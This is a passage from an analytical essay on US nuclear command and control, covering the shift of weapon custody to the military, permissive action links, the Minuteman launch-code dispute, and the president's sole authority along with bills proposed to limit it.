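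From 1950 to 1967 the presidents made every important transfer decision. The commission proposed some transfers, agreed to most and learned of one after the fact. The Defense Department's historians describe no case in which it refused an order to deliver, but they do describe presidents who took its views into account, as Eisenhower may have done over the high-yield weapons. A president could have ignored those views without a new law.

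### Why the weapons moved

Wellerstein (2012) argues in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* that the military gained custody gradually, through a long run of small decisions and without any explicit change of policy. He attributes these decisions to a growing Soviet threat, an Atomic Energy Commission that cared less about custody after Lilienthal left, and changes in weapon design.

The record supports much of Wellerstein's account. The Joint Chiefs' 1954 request for storage buildings turned into a request for custody, and the custodians, at first civilians, were military officers within about a year and a half. Nobody in 1950 could have read Truman's approval of 90 training assemblies as a decision to give up civilian custody. But three of the decisions were large. The 1952 paper stated a general rule for dividing the stockpile, and Truman approved it as policy. Eisenhower's decision of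 December 1954 committed him to large-scale dispersal, and the military's share rose from 10 to 34 percent by the following June. His order of February 1959 abolished a distinction he had drawn himself. Wellerstein is more convincing when he describes how the commission's resistance wore away than when he argues that there was no policy.

War scares mattered most at the beginning, when the Korean War led the United States to send assemblies to Britain and nine bombs to Guam. The much larger transfers after 1954 followed from plans for fighting a war that might start with little warning. In 1955 the Joint Chiefs pointed out that commanders expected to use a major portion of their weapons within the first few days of a war, so the weapons had to be with them when it began. Later in the decade the Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers, kept more and more of its aircraft ready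 to take off within fifteen minutes. A bomber could not meet that standard if it had to wait for its bomb and the order alone took twelve minutes to reach the storage plant.

Overseas bases also strengthened the case for military custody, since distance made late delivery riskier. For a while, though, concerns about security at those bases favored the commission. In 1952 the president declined to widen the deployments because he was uneasy about political instability in one proposed location and was inclined to consider the security of the non-nuclear parts as important as that of the cores.

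Weapon design later contributed to the transfer. Split custody had depended on civilians locking away the capsules, but a sealed-pit weapon has its core built in and no separate capsule. A custodian could still hold back another essential part, as the detachments at the Nike Hercules sites did with the plug that armed the warhead, but this was not practical for every weapon. In 1960 the Department of Defense took the position that removing a vital part from the Thor and Jupiter ballistic missiles would slow their launch too much and might make the system less safe. By the mid-1960s many warheads sat on missiles in silos and submarines, and the department's historians give this as a main reason commission custody had become unworkable.

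Sealed weapons can explain only part of the shift to military custody. The military received complete bombs with removable capsules as early as 1951, and it held more than half the stockpile by June 1958 at the latest, before the January 1959 authorization set aside sealed-pit weapons for air defense and antisubmarine use. Sealed designs probably contributed less to causing the shift than to making it harder to reverse. Wellerstein adds that designers could have made weapons suited to civilian custody if that had been the main concern.

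### Assertive and delegative control

Feaver's *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) uses this history to build a general model of how governments control nuclear weapons. Under assertive control, which favors the "never" side of the always/never dilemma, political leaders keep the weapons centralized under their own authority. Under delegative control, which favors the "always" side, lower-ranking commanders have both the authority and the ability to use them. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes states as moving between the two depending on how much weight they give to urgency.

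Feaver's chapter titles date the American shifts between assertive and delegative control. Assertive control began with the 1946 Act and was first tested in 1948 and 1949. He places a "breach" in 1950–1952, a change to delegative control in 1953–1958, and a "resurgence" of assertive control in 1959–1962. The first part of this chronology fits the table well, since the military held almost none of the stockpile until 1953 and more than half of it by 1958.

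Custody figures do not show the resurgence of assertive control in Feaver's cycle. The military's holdings more than doubled in the year to June 1959, and Wellerstein puts its share at 90 percent when Eisenhower left office in 1961. Control tightened in other ways during those years. The 1960 agreement took away the field commanders' power to trigger a transfer. Congressional inspectors who examined American weapons in Europe that year recommended coded locks on all of them, and the new Kennedy administration set out to regain control from above. The Department of Defense's historians remark that the department had won the battle for custody but was "soon to lose the war for control of nuclear weapons." Feaver's cycle survives if assertive control can take forms other than custody, but then knowing who held the weapons in a given year is not enough to place that year in the cycle.

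Arceneaux (2019), in *Beyond the Rubicon*, a dissertation on nuclear command in India, Pakistan and South Africa, objects that Feaver's two categories ignore time. Every government must eventually hand weapons to the people who will launch them, so he asks when. He adds a third type, conditional control, in which leaders keep the weapons centralized in peacetime but give commanders the ability to use them early in a crisis. This describes the 1956 arrangement better than either of Feaver's categories. The commission still held more than 60 percent of the stockpile that June, but a commander's declaration of emergency would have ended its custody of every finished weapon. Its peacetime share of the stockpile therefore overstates how much control civilians would have kept in a crisis.

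The American sequence is also a weak test of Feaver's model, because he developed the model from it. Arceneaux similarly objects that theories in this field rest almost entirely on the American case and do not predict what happens when a country's external threats favor one kind of control and its civil-military relations favor another. In the United States in the 1950s, both mostly favored military custody, since the Soviet threat was growing and the civilian agency was losing interest in keeping the weapons.

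Feaver's two categories separate political leaders from military commanders, and the transfers did change the balance between them. In 1949 an Air Force general who wanted to start a nuclear war on his own would have had to get weapons from the commission's storage sites. Ten years later many of his crews had complete weapons within reach, and the president relied on their discipline and on the procedures for authenticating orders. The transfers did not change the president's right to order an attack, but they made it easier for someone else to attack without his order.

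## Permissive action links: what the locks enforce and against whom

### American bombs under allied aircraft

In 1960, some American nuclear bombs in Europe were mounted on NATO allies' aircraft. The aircraft stood on quick-reaction alert, ready to take off at the first warning, with allied pilots in the cockpits. American law barred the transfer of nuclear weapons to these countries, so American servicemen kept formal custody of the bombs. The Joint Committee had assured the rest of Congress in 1958 that US forces would keep custody, but its members now doubted that the assurance was true.

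The question first arose over the "two-key" arrangement for Thor and Jupiter missiles in allied hands. In *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* (1960), Ramey, who worked for the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (JCAE), complained that the Defense Department had not officially told the committee about the arrangement until the committee asked. He thought it gave the United States at most joint possession of the warheads. Late that year, five committee members led by Representative Chet Holifield visited more than fifteen nuclear installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey, with scientists from the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories.

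At a German airfield, the only sign of American control over a loaded aircraft was an eighteen-year-old sentry with a carbine. A visitor asked what he would do if the pilot suddenly decided to take off, and the sentry said he would shoot the pilot. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist, told him to shoot the bomb. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist, quotes the story in a survey of published work on nuclear locks on a Columbia University web page. The author he quotes called the exact details hazy.

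Holifield sent the group's report to President Kennedy on 15 February 1961. In the covering letter, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961) warned him of the risk of unauthorized use and accidental detonation under a "fictional" system of custody. Holifield explained the worry more fully to General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at a closed meeting transcribed in the Joint Committee's *Executive Session* (1962). He pointed out that the Atomic Energy Act used the terms "transfer" and "possession" but did not define custody. In his view, the United States had in effect given up possession of the bombs on alert aircraft.

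He was thinking mainly of spies, saboteurs and what he called a "Colonel's Revolt" in a country with a weak government. France was one of his examples. He had just read that machine-gun bullets had hit President Charles de Gaulle's car, and he did not know who might come to power if the next attempt succeeded.

### What Kennedy ordered

During the 1960 trip, Agnew had suggested an electronic lock on the weapons, with Americans holding the master control. The weapons laboratories began developing one soon after the trip. Meanwhile, Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, halted the dispersal of weapons to allied forces until plans for the locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive. OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part II* describes a study of weapons in Europe during the Berlin crisis by a task force under General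 Partridge. The task force found the safeguards on weapons under US control adequate but recommended new steps to keep anyone from seizing the weapons assigned to allied forces.

Kennedy had decided to resume the dispersals by 1 May 1962, the date of the *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962). Four weeks later his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, sent him a review of the available locks, which is attached to the order that followed, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962).

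Wiesner listed four possible purposes for a lock. It might guard against a single deranged person, satisfy the legal and political requirements of US control, prevent American or allied troops from using weapons without authority in a crisis or a battle, or make the weapons useless to a foreign power or an organized group that seized them. He thought each was technically harder to achieve than the one before. Existing safeguards provided some protection against a deranged individual, but no available lock could fully defeat a well-organized seizure. That would require developing a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to get around the lock.

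He did not address the legal requirements, which he said were beyond the scope of his review, so the committee's original question of whether a bomb on a plane flown by a foreign pilot was still in American possession remained open. A lock would give the Americans technical control of the bomb, but the bomb would still be on an allied aircraft. In September 1962, three months after Kennedy's order, Holifield was still complaining that American possession was a fiction and suggesting that Congress change the law.

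The Atomic Energy Commission had estimated the cost and timing of five programs, each broader than the last.

| Option | Weapons to receive locks | Installation complete | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter warheads in Turkey and Italy, and bombs for allied aircraft on alert | June 1963 | $2.9 million |
| II | All weapons assigned to allied forces, except those for British systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million |
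| III | All weapons assigned to allied forces | December 1963 | $10.2 million |
| IV | Option III plus US weapons committed to NATO, except those on US systems based in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million |
| V | Option IV plus US weapons based in Britain and on carriers in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million |

On 6 June Kennedy chose Option V. He committed the government to buying locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, "for both non-U.S. and U.S. forces." He also asked the Commission for urgent research on more advanced devices.

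His order does not explain why it included American forces. Holifield believed that officials at the White House and in the State and Defense Departments wanted to treat all the allies uniformly. He cited a recent decision to keep two-stage weapons, the most powerful kind, off allied alert aircraft, which had led the United States to remove them from its own alert aircraft as well. The Germans and Italians would have accepted locks on everyone's weapons more easily than locks on theirs alone. But Wiesner had also listed unauthorized use "by our own or allied military forces" as a danger, and Option V included bombs on American carriers, which no ally could easily seize. Both diplomacy and worry about American troops could have led Kennedy to include American forces, and the documents do not show which mattered more to him.

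### The Joint Chiefs' objection

Lemnitzer accepted that locks were useful where foreigners might get hold of a weapon, but he objected to hurrying them onto weapons that only Americans held. He told the committee that communications would be fragile in a nuclear war, and that he did not want American troops to find their weapons inoperative because an explosion had destroyed a headquarters. He said "we can be disarmed, in effect," by a device that kept commanders from using their weapons.

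The committee mostly agreed with him. Holifield said the program had gone further than its sponsors expected, and locks on weapons aboard American ships might cause delay for no benefit. The committee, which had first pressed for the locks, wanted them to protect the weapons from allies and saboteurs, not to restrain American officers.

Wiesner had anticipated the objection in his May memorandum. He wrote that the devices were simple and that people now generally agreed they would not make the weapons less reliable. He argued that a headquarters could send the lock's number wherever it could send the order to fire, and suggested that if the system could not transmit an order, there was no real control to preserve. If a crisis demanded it, commanders could give the number to the American custodian at the base, which would restore the readiness the weapons had without locks.

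His reply is convincing for a unit that may fire only on an order from above. If neither the order nor the number gets through, the lock only stops the unit from firing without authorization. But the reply does not answer Lemnitzer for a commander with predelegated authority, who needs the number in advance because he may have to fire when his superiors are dead or out of reach.

Wiesner's last concession also left open who would hold the numbers that opened the locks. Kennedy ordered the government to buy the locks, but the memorandum allowed the numbers to be kept "at any echelon of command." If a distant headquarters held the number, the lock would stop both the allied pilot and the American custodian, but if the custodian held it, the lock would stop only the pilot.

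### How the locks work

A PAL interrupts a circuit that a weapon needs to arm. The right code closes the circuit, and without that code the weapon cannot produce a nuclear explosion. Entering the code does not by itself set off a detonation, because a crew must still deliver the weapon and its accident sensors must register a real flight.

The earliest devices were ordinary combination locks that blocked a socket or covered the arming controls. Later types were electromechanical, then partly electronic. The descriptions below come from Bellovin's survey. He claims no expertise in weapon design and warns that sources differ on some details, such as whether the first missile locks took four digits or five.

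| Type | Code length | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Combination lock | 3 digits, later 4 | With four digits, two people could each know half |
| Category A | 4 digits | Used on missiles; the crew entered the code with a portable device |
| Category B | 4 digits | Used on bombs; a crew could operate it from the cockpit, and could check the code, relock the weapon or change the code |
| Category C | 6 digits | Too many wrong codes disabled the weapon |
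| Category D | 6 digits | Accepted several codes, for unlocking groups of weapons, for training or for disabling a weapon |
| Category F | 12 digits | Otherwise similar to Category D |

The longer codes and the limit on wrong guesses make the lock harder for a thief to beat. The later types also disable the weapon if someone tries to bypass the lock, a capability Wiesner had said was missing in 1962. Bellovin quotes a 1987 study by Peter Stein and Peter Feaver, who reported a general belief that even a thief with the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not detonate such a weapon without the code. Outsiders cannot check this because the designs are secret.

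Category D's multiple codes let a headquarters unlock one group of weapons with a single message while the rest stay locked. A president could then authorize a few battlefield weapons without unlocking the whole arsenal in Europe.

A unit must receive two messages before it can lawfully use a locked weapon. One carries the order and proof that it is authentic, and the other carries the unlock code. They may travel together, but Feaver insists on distinguishing them because someone may have one without the other. The president's personal codes belong to the first message and do not unlock any weapon.

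Bellovin found that the military distributes the unlock codes fairly widely, though not to the officers in charge of individual weapons. It holds the authorization codes much more closely. Some air bases appear to keep encrypted unlock codes, which are among the first things staff must destroy in an emergency. Donald Cotter, whom Bellovin quotes, described the distribution as a compromise. Spreading the codes too widely could weaken control, but if only a few places held them, an enemy could disable the weapons by attacking those places. The planners gave high priority to surviving an attack.

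The Minuteman III, a long-range missile based in silos in the United States, has a related system today. According to Air Force Global Strike Command, the codes for enabling and launching it come from the National Security Agency, which makes the government's codes, and US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. An officer at Global Strike Command compared enabling the missile to cocking a pistol. Once it is enabled, each member of the two-person crew must still cast a "launch vote."

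### Slow coverage

In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) put the NATO program among the government's most pressing projects. The first locks came too late for the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the Turks controlled the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and the Americans controlled the warheads. According to Bellovin, Kennedy had the Joint Chiefs order the American commander in Turkey to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's explicit permission. Without locks, Kennedy had to depend on the commander to carry out that order under pressure.

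Installation also took longer than Wiesner had predicted. He had expected the broadest program to be finished by August 1964, but the Department of Defense's *Letter to McGeorge Bundy from the Deputy Secretary of Defense* (1964), sent that July, came with a revised schedule that ran to 1966. In 1974, during an armed quarrel between two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, the defense secretary learned that many battlefield nuclear weapons still had no PALs and that some of those countries' commanders wanted the weapons. Bellovin, who takes this from the memoir of the former official Thomas Reed, writes that complete coverage took two more years. In 1981, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks.

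Officials considered locks for Minuteman early on, but in August 1963 the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed any decision until a feasibility report was ready. Bombers and long-range missiles received comparable controls only in 1976 and 1977, and these often lock the aircraft or missile instead of the warhead. A B-1 crew on alert, for instance, takes off with its bombs already unlocked but cannot release them until it receives a further code.

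Submarines were the last to get use controls. For decades, firing a submarine's missiles required several keys and the cooperation of much of the crew, but no code from outside. The Navy defended this by arguing that foreigners had no access to the boats, the risk of capture was small and messages might not get through. In 1997 it was planning to add use controls to its missile submarines, and Bellovin reports that it has since done so.

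This order broadly follows the risk that an outsider would take a weapon, rather than the risk that an American commander would start a war. Bellovin quotes a general who had worried that his superior, Thomas Power of the Strategic Air Command, was unstable and could launch the bomber force under certain conditions. Power's command had no comparable control on its missiles and bombers until more than a decade after the first locks went to Europe.

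### The zeros on the Minuteman panel

Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who later founded a movement to abolish nuclear weapons, argued in 2004 that even installed locks had done nothing for years, because the Strategic Air Command had set the Minuteman unlock code to eight zeros and every crew knew it. Gizmodo's *For 20 Years the Nuclear Launch Code at US Minuteman Silos Was 00000000* (2013) revived the story, and members of the House Armed Services Committee then asked the Pentagon whether it was true. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reported that the military denied any crew had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman.

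Blair (2015) replied by citing Air Force manuals. The launch panel had eight wheels for entering a code, and a manual in force in June 1973 instructed crews to keep them at 00000000 under normal conditions. The launch checklist included turning the switch that enabled the missiles, but not entering a new code first. In 1977 the command replaced the panels, and crews then had to dial in a code that arrived with the launch order. The March 1978 checklist included this step.

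Blair also quoted the Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977. According to the history, the command wanted to relax the two-person rule so that one officer of each two-person crew could sleep during a shift. To compensate, it had to end the launch center's "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from the center. This is the best evidence in the dispute over the zeros, because the command compiled the history long before the dispute began. It shows that each crew had the enabling code for its missiles before the change, though it does not state that the code was 00000000.

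The two sides may partly disagree about what "code" means. The 1973 manual, as Blair quotes it, describes a "secure code" that became available when a crew member turned the switch. The zeros could have been the resting position of the wheels, with the real code stored in the equipment. In that case the denial might be literally accurate, but crews could still enable their missiles without anything from higher command. Blair's evidence that they could do so is strong, and the reported denial does not address it.

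Other parts of Blair's account are weaker. He said the zeros violated the spirit of Kennedy's 1962 directive, but that order, issued in June, covered weapons assigned to NATO, not missiles in American silos. The press dated the zeros from 1962, but in August 1963 the Defense Department still had not decided whether to fit Minuteman with a lock. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objected that Blair had confused two devices. A PAL is inside the weapon, while the Minuteman panel controlled the missile's launch. He added that PALs had nothing to do with American launch officers and were meant for weapons that an enemy or ally might capture. That goes too far, since Wiesner listed protection against a deranged individual and against unauthorized use by American forces among the locks' possible aims. But Bellovin is right that Congress had been worried mainly about allies.

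The panel was one of several safeguards. HuffPost, citing the Air Force's museum, reported that the others included locked safes, launch codes that the crew had to verify, and keys that two people had to turn together. These could stop one rogue officer but offered less protection against two who agreed to act without an order. Blair considered the 1977 panel the first technical obstacle to such a launch.

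The Minuteman lock was supposed to restrain officers of the Strategic Air Command, but the Command also ran the equipment and wrote the checklists. It could nullify the lock by leaving the enabling code in the launch center. It made the lock effective when doing so served its own aim of running the missiles with fewer people.

### A valid order from the president

A lock with a well-guarded code stops a thief, an allied pilot or a rogue American officer from arming the weapon, because someone else controls the code.

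An order from the president releases the unlock code. Suppose that in the 1980s a president orders an American squadron in Germany, with locked bombs on its aircraft, to carry out a strike that his advisers think insane. He identifies himself with his personal codes. Officers format the order, attach proof of its authenticity and send it down the chain of command. The unlock code goes out with the order, or a headquarters that holds the code releases it when the order arrives. The squadron confirms that the order is genuine, a crew member enters the code, and the lock opens as it would have for a president responding to an attack.

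One of the officers along the way could refuse to send the code. This would be more effective than a pilot's refusal, since even a willing crew would have bombs that did not work. But the officer, not the lock, would be stopping the president, and he would be disobeying an authentic order from his commander in chief. The president could dismiss him or go around him. The military stores unlock codes in more than one place so that an enemy cannot disable the weapons by destroying a single headquarters, and a president refused by one headquarters could therefore turn to another. If any one holder's code is enough, every holder who can be reached would have to refuse.

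The locks also strengthened the president's position. Before the 1960s he could forbid the use of a weapon in Europe, but he relied on the people who held it to obey. Once the weapon had a PAL and the code was kept elsewhere, the lock physically prevented them from using it unless he released the code. His officers and allies gained no similar power over him, because the lock did not require anyone else to agree to his decision.

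## The president's sole authority in law and procedure, and the bills to limit it

### Where the authority comes from

No statute gives the president the authority to order the use of a nuclear weapon, and none requires him to get anyone's agreement first. His authority comes from the Constitution, which makes him commander in chief of the armed forces, and from the Truman administration's 1948 decision to leave the choice to the president.

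That decision answered Royall's complaint that nobody had settled who could order an atomic attack. NSC-30, a National Security Council paper dated 10 September 1948, directed the armed forces to plan for the prompt use of atomic weapons but left the decision to use them to "the Chief Executive when he considers such decision to be required." It set no conditions for his judgment and named nobody he had to consult. It also advised against deciding in advance whether the country would use the bomb in a future war. The council was choosing between the president and the generals, and NSC-30 did not discuss whether anyone should check the president.

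Two years later the White House described this policy as law. At a press conference on 30 November 1950, Truman gave the impression that the commander in Korea might decide whether to use the bomb. His staff corrected this the same day, stating that "by law, only the President can authorize the use of the atom bomb." The nearest thing to such a law was the delivery clause of the 1946 Act, which had much the same effect only while the commission held every complete bomb. Once the military had custody, the president's sole authority rested on policy and on a reading of the Constitution.

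The Congressional Research Service describes the authority to order a nuclear strike as inherent in the president's role as commander in chief, which suggests that Congress cannot easily take it away, since Congress never granted it. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who has sponsored one of the bills to limit this authority, draws the opposite conclusion from the same clause of the Constitution. According to a background paper from his office, the Constitution does not define what a commander in chief may do, and this leaves Congress room to take part in decisions about nuclear weapons. No court has ruled on the question, because Congress has never passed a limit for a president to challenge.

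### From the briefcase to the launch crew

A military aide stays near the president with a briefcase, the "football," which contains the attack options the armed forces have prepared. The president carries a card of identity codes, the "biscuit." Blair, the former Minuteman officer, described the rest of the sequence for an account Bloomberg published in January 2017.

The president would first confer with his advisers and commanders, for as long or as briefly as he liked. Once he chose an option, a senior officer in the Pentagon's war room would read him a two-letter challenge, and he would answer with the matching letters from his card. The war room would then send the crews an order of about 150 characters, identifying the war plan and launch time and including the codes to authenticate the order and unlock the missiles. The crews would compare the authentication codes with sealed copies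 from their safes. Blair estimated that land-based missiles could launch about five minutes after the president's decision, and submarine missiles after about fifteen.

| Step | Who acts | How many people it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the attack | The president | One |
| Confirming his identity | The president and a war room officer | Two, but the officer checks only who is speaking |
| Sending the order | War room staff | Two to handle the sealed codes, with no say over the attack |
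| Launching from silos | Five crews of two officers each | Both officers in a crew, and two crews of the five |
| Launching from a submarine | The captain, the executive officer and other crew members | Several |

The secretary of defense is not in the table. He ordinarily stands between the president and the field commanders in the chain of command, and he would probably join the conference, but the procedure does not require his agreement.

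The two-person rule applies at every stage after the president's choice. At the silos, a launch also requires two of a squadron's five crews, so an officer who wanted to start a war without an order would need his partner and a second crew to join him. The same threshold makes it hard to stop a valid order. Because any two crews can launch the squadron's missiles, at least four would have to refuse. That takes a minimum of four officers, one in each of four launch centers, who cannot see each other and have only minutes to decide. The designers had good reason to set the threshold this low, since an enemy might destroy some of the launch centers, but a crew's refusal has the same effect as the loss of its launch center.

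### Permission in advance

In 1956 Eisenhower gave permission to use nuclear weapons against attacking aircraft. He issued a broader authorization in May 1957, and by the end of 1959 his senior commanders had instructions for using it. They could use nuclear weapons to defend the country and its forces if an attack left no time to get a decision from the president or his successor.

The permission remained in place after Eisenhower left office. According to the *Editorial Note* in the U.S. State Department's published volumes of diplomatic documents, Gerald Ford became president at noon on 9 August 1974 and was briefed on the nuclear war plan that afternoon. The same day he sent Defense Secretary James Schlesinger a memorandum that put into effect instructions for using nuclear weapons in a national emergency, under procedures dating from the Eisenhower administration. Schlesinger later said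 that in Nixon's last days he had told commanders to check unusual orders with him. Ford's memorandum dealt with the separate danger that commanders might need to act when they could not reach a president.

Ford's haste suggests that officials regarded the permission as personal to each president, so a new president had to renew it. But the note has only one sentence on the memorandum and does not list the commanders it covered or the conditions it set.

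Predelegation was an exception to the president's sole authority, but the president granted it and could withdraw it at any time. It gave no commander a right to refuse his orders. The public does not know whether any such permission is in force today.

### First use without Congress

Few lawyers dispute that the president may respond to a nuclear attack on the United States without asking Congress. Lawyers disagree about first use, a nuclear strike against a country that has not used nuclear weapons.

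The findings of the U.S. Senate's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 192, contain the best short statement of the case for requiring Congress's approval. Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts introduced the bill with six colleagues. Markey argues that a nuclear first strike without a declaration of war would violate the Constitution, because it would be a major act of war and the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. He also relies on the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which allows a president to send forces into hostilities only after a declaration of war, with specific statutory authority, or in an emergency created by an attack on the United States or its forces.

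Presidents have long treated that list as incomplete, and the Trump administration argues that the 1973 resolution itself is unconstitutional. No court has tested that theory, according to CBS News' *House votes to rein in Trump on Iran*.

A president's lawyers have a stronger argument if a war is already under way, because choosing between weapons then looks like the battlefield decisions that commanders in chief have always made. Truman did not ask Congress before he dropped the bomb on Hiroshima, but Congress had declared war on Japan more than three years earlier. S. 192 would require not just a declaration of war by Congress but one "that expressly authorizes such strike." The bill's constitutional finding covers only strikes without a declaration of war, so this extra requirement has less support and would be the easiest part to challenge.

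Much of the argument therefore depends on whether a nuclear first strike starts a war or is a way of fighting one. The current war with Iran, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, does not fit either description neatly. The administration briefed congressional leaders that week but launched the strikes without congressional authorization (KIOS, *Iran strikes were launched without approval from Congress, deeply dividing lawmakers*, 2026). If Trump used a nuclear weapon there, he would be escalating a war that Congress had never approved, rather than starting one.

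### The duty to refuse and the 2017 hearing

On 14 November 2017 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held what was widely reported as the first congressional hearing on the president's nuclear authority since 1976. Its chairman, Bob Corker, was a Republican who had recently quarreled in public with President Donald Trump. The witnesses were Kehler, the retired commander of the nuclear forces; Feaver; and Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official.

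Kehler, who held that the military must follow only legal orders, told the senators that the laws of war apply to nuclear weapons as they do to any others. He said an attack must therefore serve a military purpose, distinguish soldiers from civilians, and avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. Military lawyers take part in planning to check that attacks meet these requirements. When senators asked what he would have done as commander if he had doubted that an order was legal, Kehler said he would have told the president that he had a question and was not ready to proceed. They asked what would happen next, and he said he did not know.

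According to McKeon, if a commander balked, the president could have the secretary of defense order the commander to go ahead, and if that failed, the president could replace either of them. McKeon thought this would produce a constitutional crisis, but he did not suggest that it would prevent the launch.

Feaver distinguished two situations. In one, the military wakes the president to report an incoming attack, and he has minutes to decide. In the other, the president wakes the military and demands a strike nobody expected. He would then need many people to cooperate, and they would ask him why. Most of the proposed reforms concern only the second situation.

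Officers have a duty to refuse illegal orders, but it is hard to use. Military law presumes that an order is lawful unless it is plainly criminal, and the presumption is stronger for an attack plan from the briefcase because lawyers have already reviewed it. An officer's remaining doubts would be about the circumstances, such as whether the enemy really posed a threat that justified the strike, and most officers would know least about those. A crew in a silo sees a short coded message that does not give the president's reasons. Probably only his senior advisers and the head of Strategic Command would have enough information to judge an order illegal, and they would have to speak up during the conference, which the president can end.

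S. 192 was meant to limit the president's authority, but it does not help a reluctant officer on this point. Its findings describe the president's sole authority as a fact and his order as one that officers "must carry out" in accordance with the Uniform Code of Military Justice. The code requires obedience only to lawful orders, so the sentence could mean only that officers must carry out lawful launch orders, but a president's lawyer would read it as Congress's agreement that officers have to obey. Corker said after the hearing that he did not see a legislative solution at that time, and the committee did not send a bill to the Senate floor.

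### The case for one decision-maker, and the case against

Supporters of sole authority first argue that a president would have little time to consult anyone. Once the warning system has detected an incoming missile and assessed the attack, he may have ten minutes or less to decide. He cannot assemble Congress in that time, and he might not be able to find the secretary of defense. An enemy who knew that a U.S. launch required several signatures could also try to kill or cut off one of the signers.

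This argument is strong for retaliation but weak for first use, because a president who strikes first chooses when to do it and can usually spend some of the preceding days obtaining approval. The hard case is an enemy who appears to be preparing a nuclear launch, which might leave only hours to act. Congress could not debate a declaration of war in that time, but two officials could sign a certificate.

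The argument from deterrence does apply to first use. American allies in Europe and Asia rely on a threat that the United States might use nuclear weapons if those allies were losing a conventional war. If that threat needed a vote in Congress, an enemy could gamble that the vote would fail. How much this matters depends on how credible enemies find the threat now, which nobody can measure directly. The argument is a strong objection to S. 192 and a much weaker one to a scheme that adds only an official's signature, since the official would normally share the president's policy.

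Supporters also argue that a general or cabinet secretary who could block the elected president would have a power over war that voters never gave them. S. 192 avoids this objection because it gives the deciding vote to Congress, whose members are also elected.

Opponents of sole authority reply that any one person can be ill, misinformed, drunk or enraged, and that the procedure works the same way for a president in any of these conditions. Common Dreams' *We Should All Be Worried*, an opinion piece from the autumn of 2026, makes this general argument and also a personal one about Trump. In *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (2026), the psychologist Paul Slovic and the political scientist Rose McDermott focus on Trump, contending that he has many of the psychological characteristics that could lead a president to use nuclear weapons unwisely.

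The personal argument explains the urgency, but it is a poor reason for a statute that would bind every later president. Opponents can also reply that voters knew Trump's character when they elected him. The general argument does not depend on who holds the office. It holds as long as some president, at some time, will give an order that almost everyone around him considers insane, and that order would go through without the statute. Any estimate of how often that might happen is a guess, but a single such order could kill millions of people.

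### Three proposals

Two of the three leading proposals to limit sole authority are bills in the Congress that ends in January 2027, and the third comes from two scholars. All three aim to leave the president free to answer a nuclear attack.

S. 192 has a House companion, H.R. 669, the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), introduced a day later, on 23 January 2025. Both bills would forbid spending federal money on a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. The House bill's sponsor, Ted Lieu of California, also sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act. His nuclear bill was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 669 (119th) Bill Overview*.

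Peters's bill, H.R. 3564 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025*, 2025), also works through spending but would require less of the president. He would have to decide that a first strike was in the country's best interests. Within the seven days before the strike, the secretary of defense would have to certify to the Speaker and the majority and minority leaders of both chambers that the decision was "valid and legal." The leaders would not have to approve. Admiral Bobby Inman, a retired director of the National Security Agency, and William Perry, a former defense secretary, support the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Scott Peters' *Rep. Peters Introduces Bill to Limit the President's Authority* (2025).

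Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, a political scientist and a law professor at Columbia University, had proposed a similar arrangement in *Foreign Affairs* in 2018. Before a first strike, the secretary of defense would certify that the order was valid and the attorney general that it was legal. Peters's bill assigns both judgments to the secretary.

| Proposal | What it requires before a first strike | When the requirement does not apply | How a president could get around it |
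|---|---|---|---|
| S. 192 and H.R. 669 | Congress declares war and expressly authorizes the strike | The defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed a nuclear strike on the United States or an ally | Treat the limit as unconstitutional, or press the two officials to confirm an attack |
| H.R. 3564 | The defense secretary certifies the decision to five congressional leaders | Declared war, response to a nuclear attack, or a warning that a missile is on its way | Replace the secretary, or rely on a missile warning |
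| Betts and Waxman | The defense secretary and the attorney general each certify the order | A nuclear attack is under way or imminent | Replace whichever official refuses |

Under S. 192, a strike counts as first use unless the secretary and the chairman have first confirmed to the president that "there has been a nuclear strike." Missiles still in the air have not struck anything, so the bill appears to forbid a president from launching on warning. If the attack killed the secretary or the chairman, the president would have to wait for an acting successor to confirm the strike. The bill would also be hard to reconcile with predelegation, because a commander who had lost contact with Washington could not know whether the president had received that confirmation.

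However, the definition does not specify who must have carried out the confirmed strike. Under a literal reading, a North Korean nuclear attack on Japan would allow the president to use nuclear weapons against Iran. A court would probably reject that reading, but no court would hear the case before the US strike on Iran.

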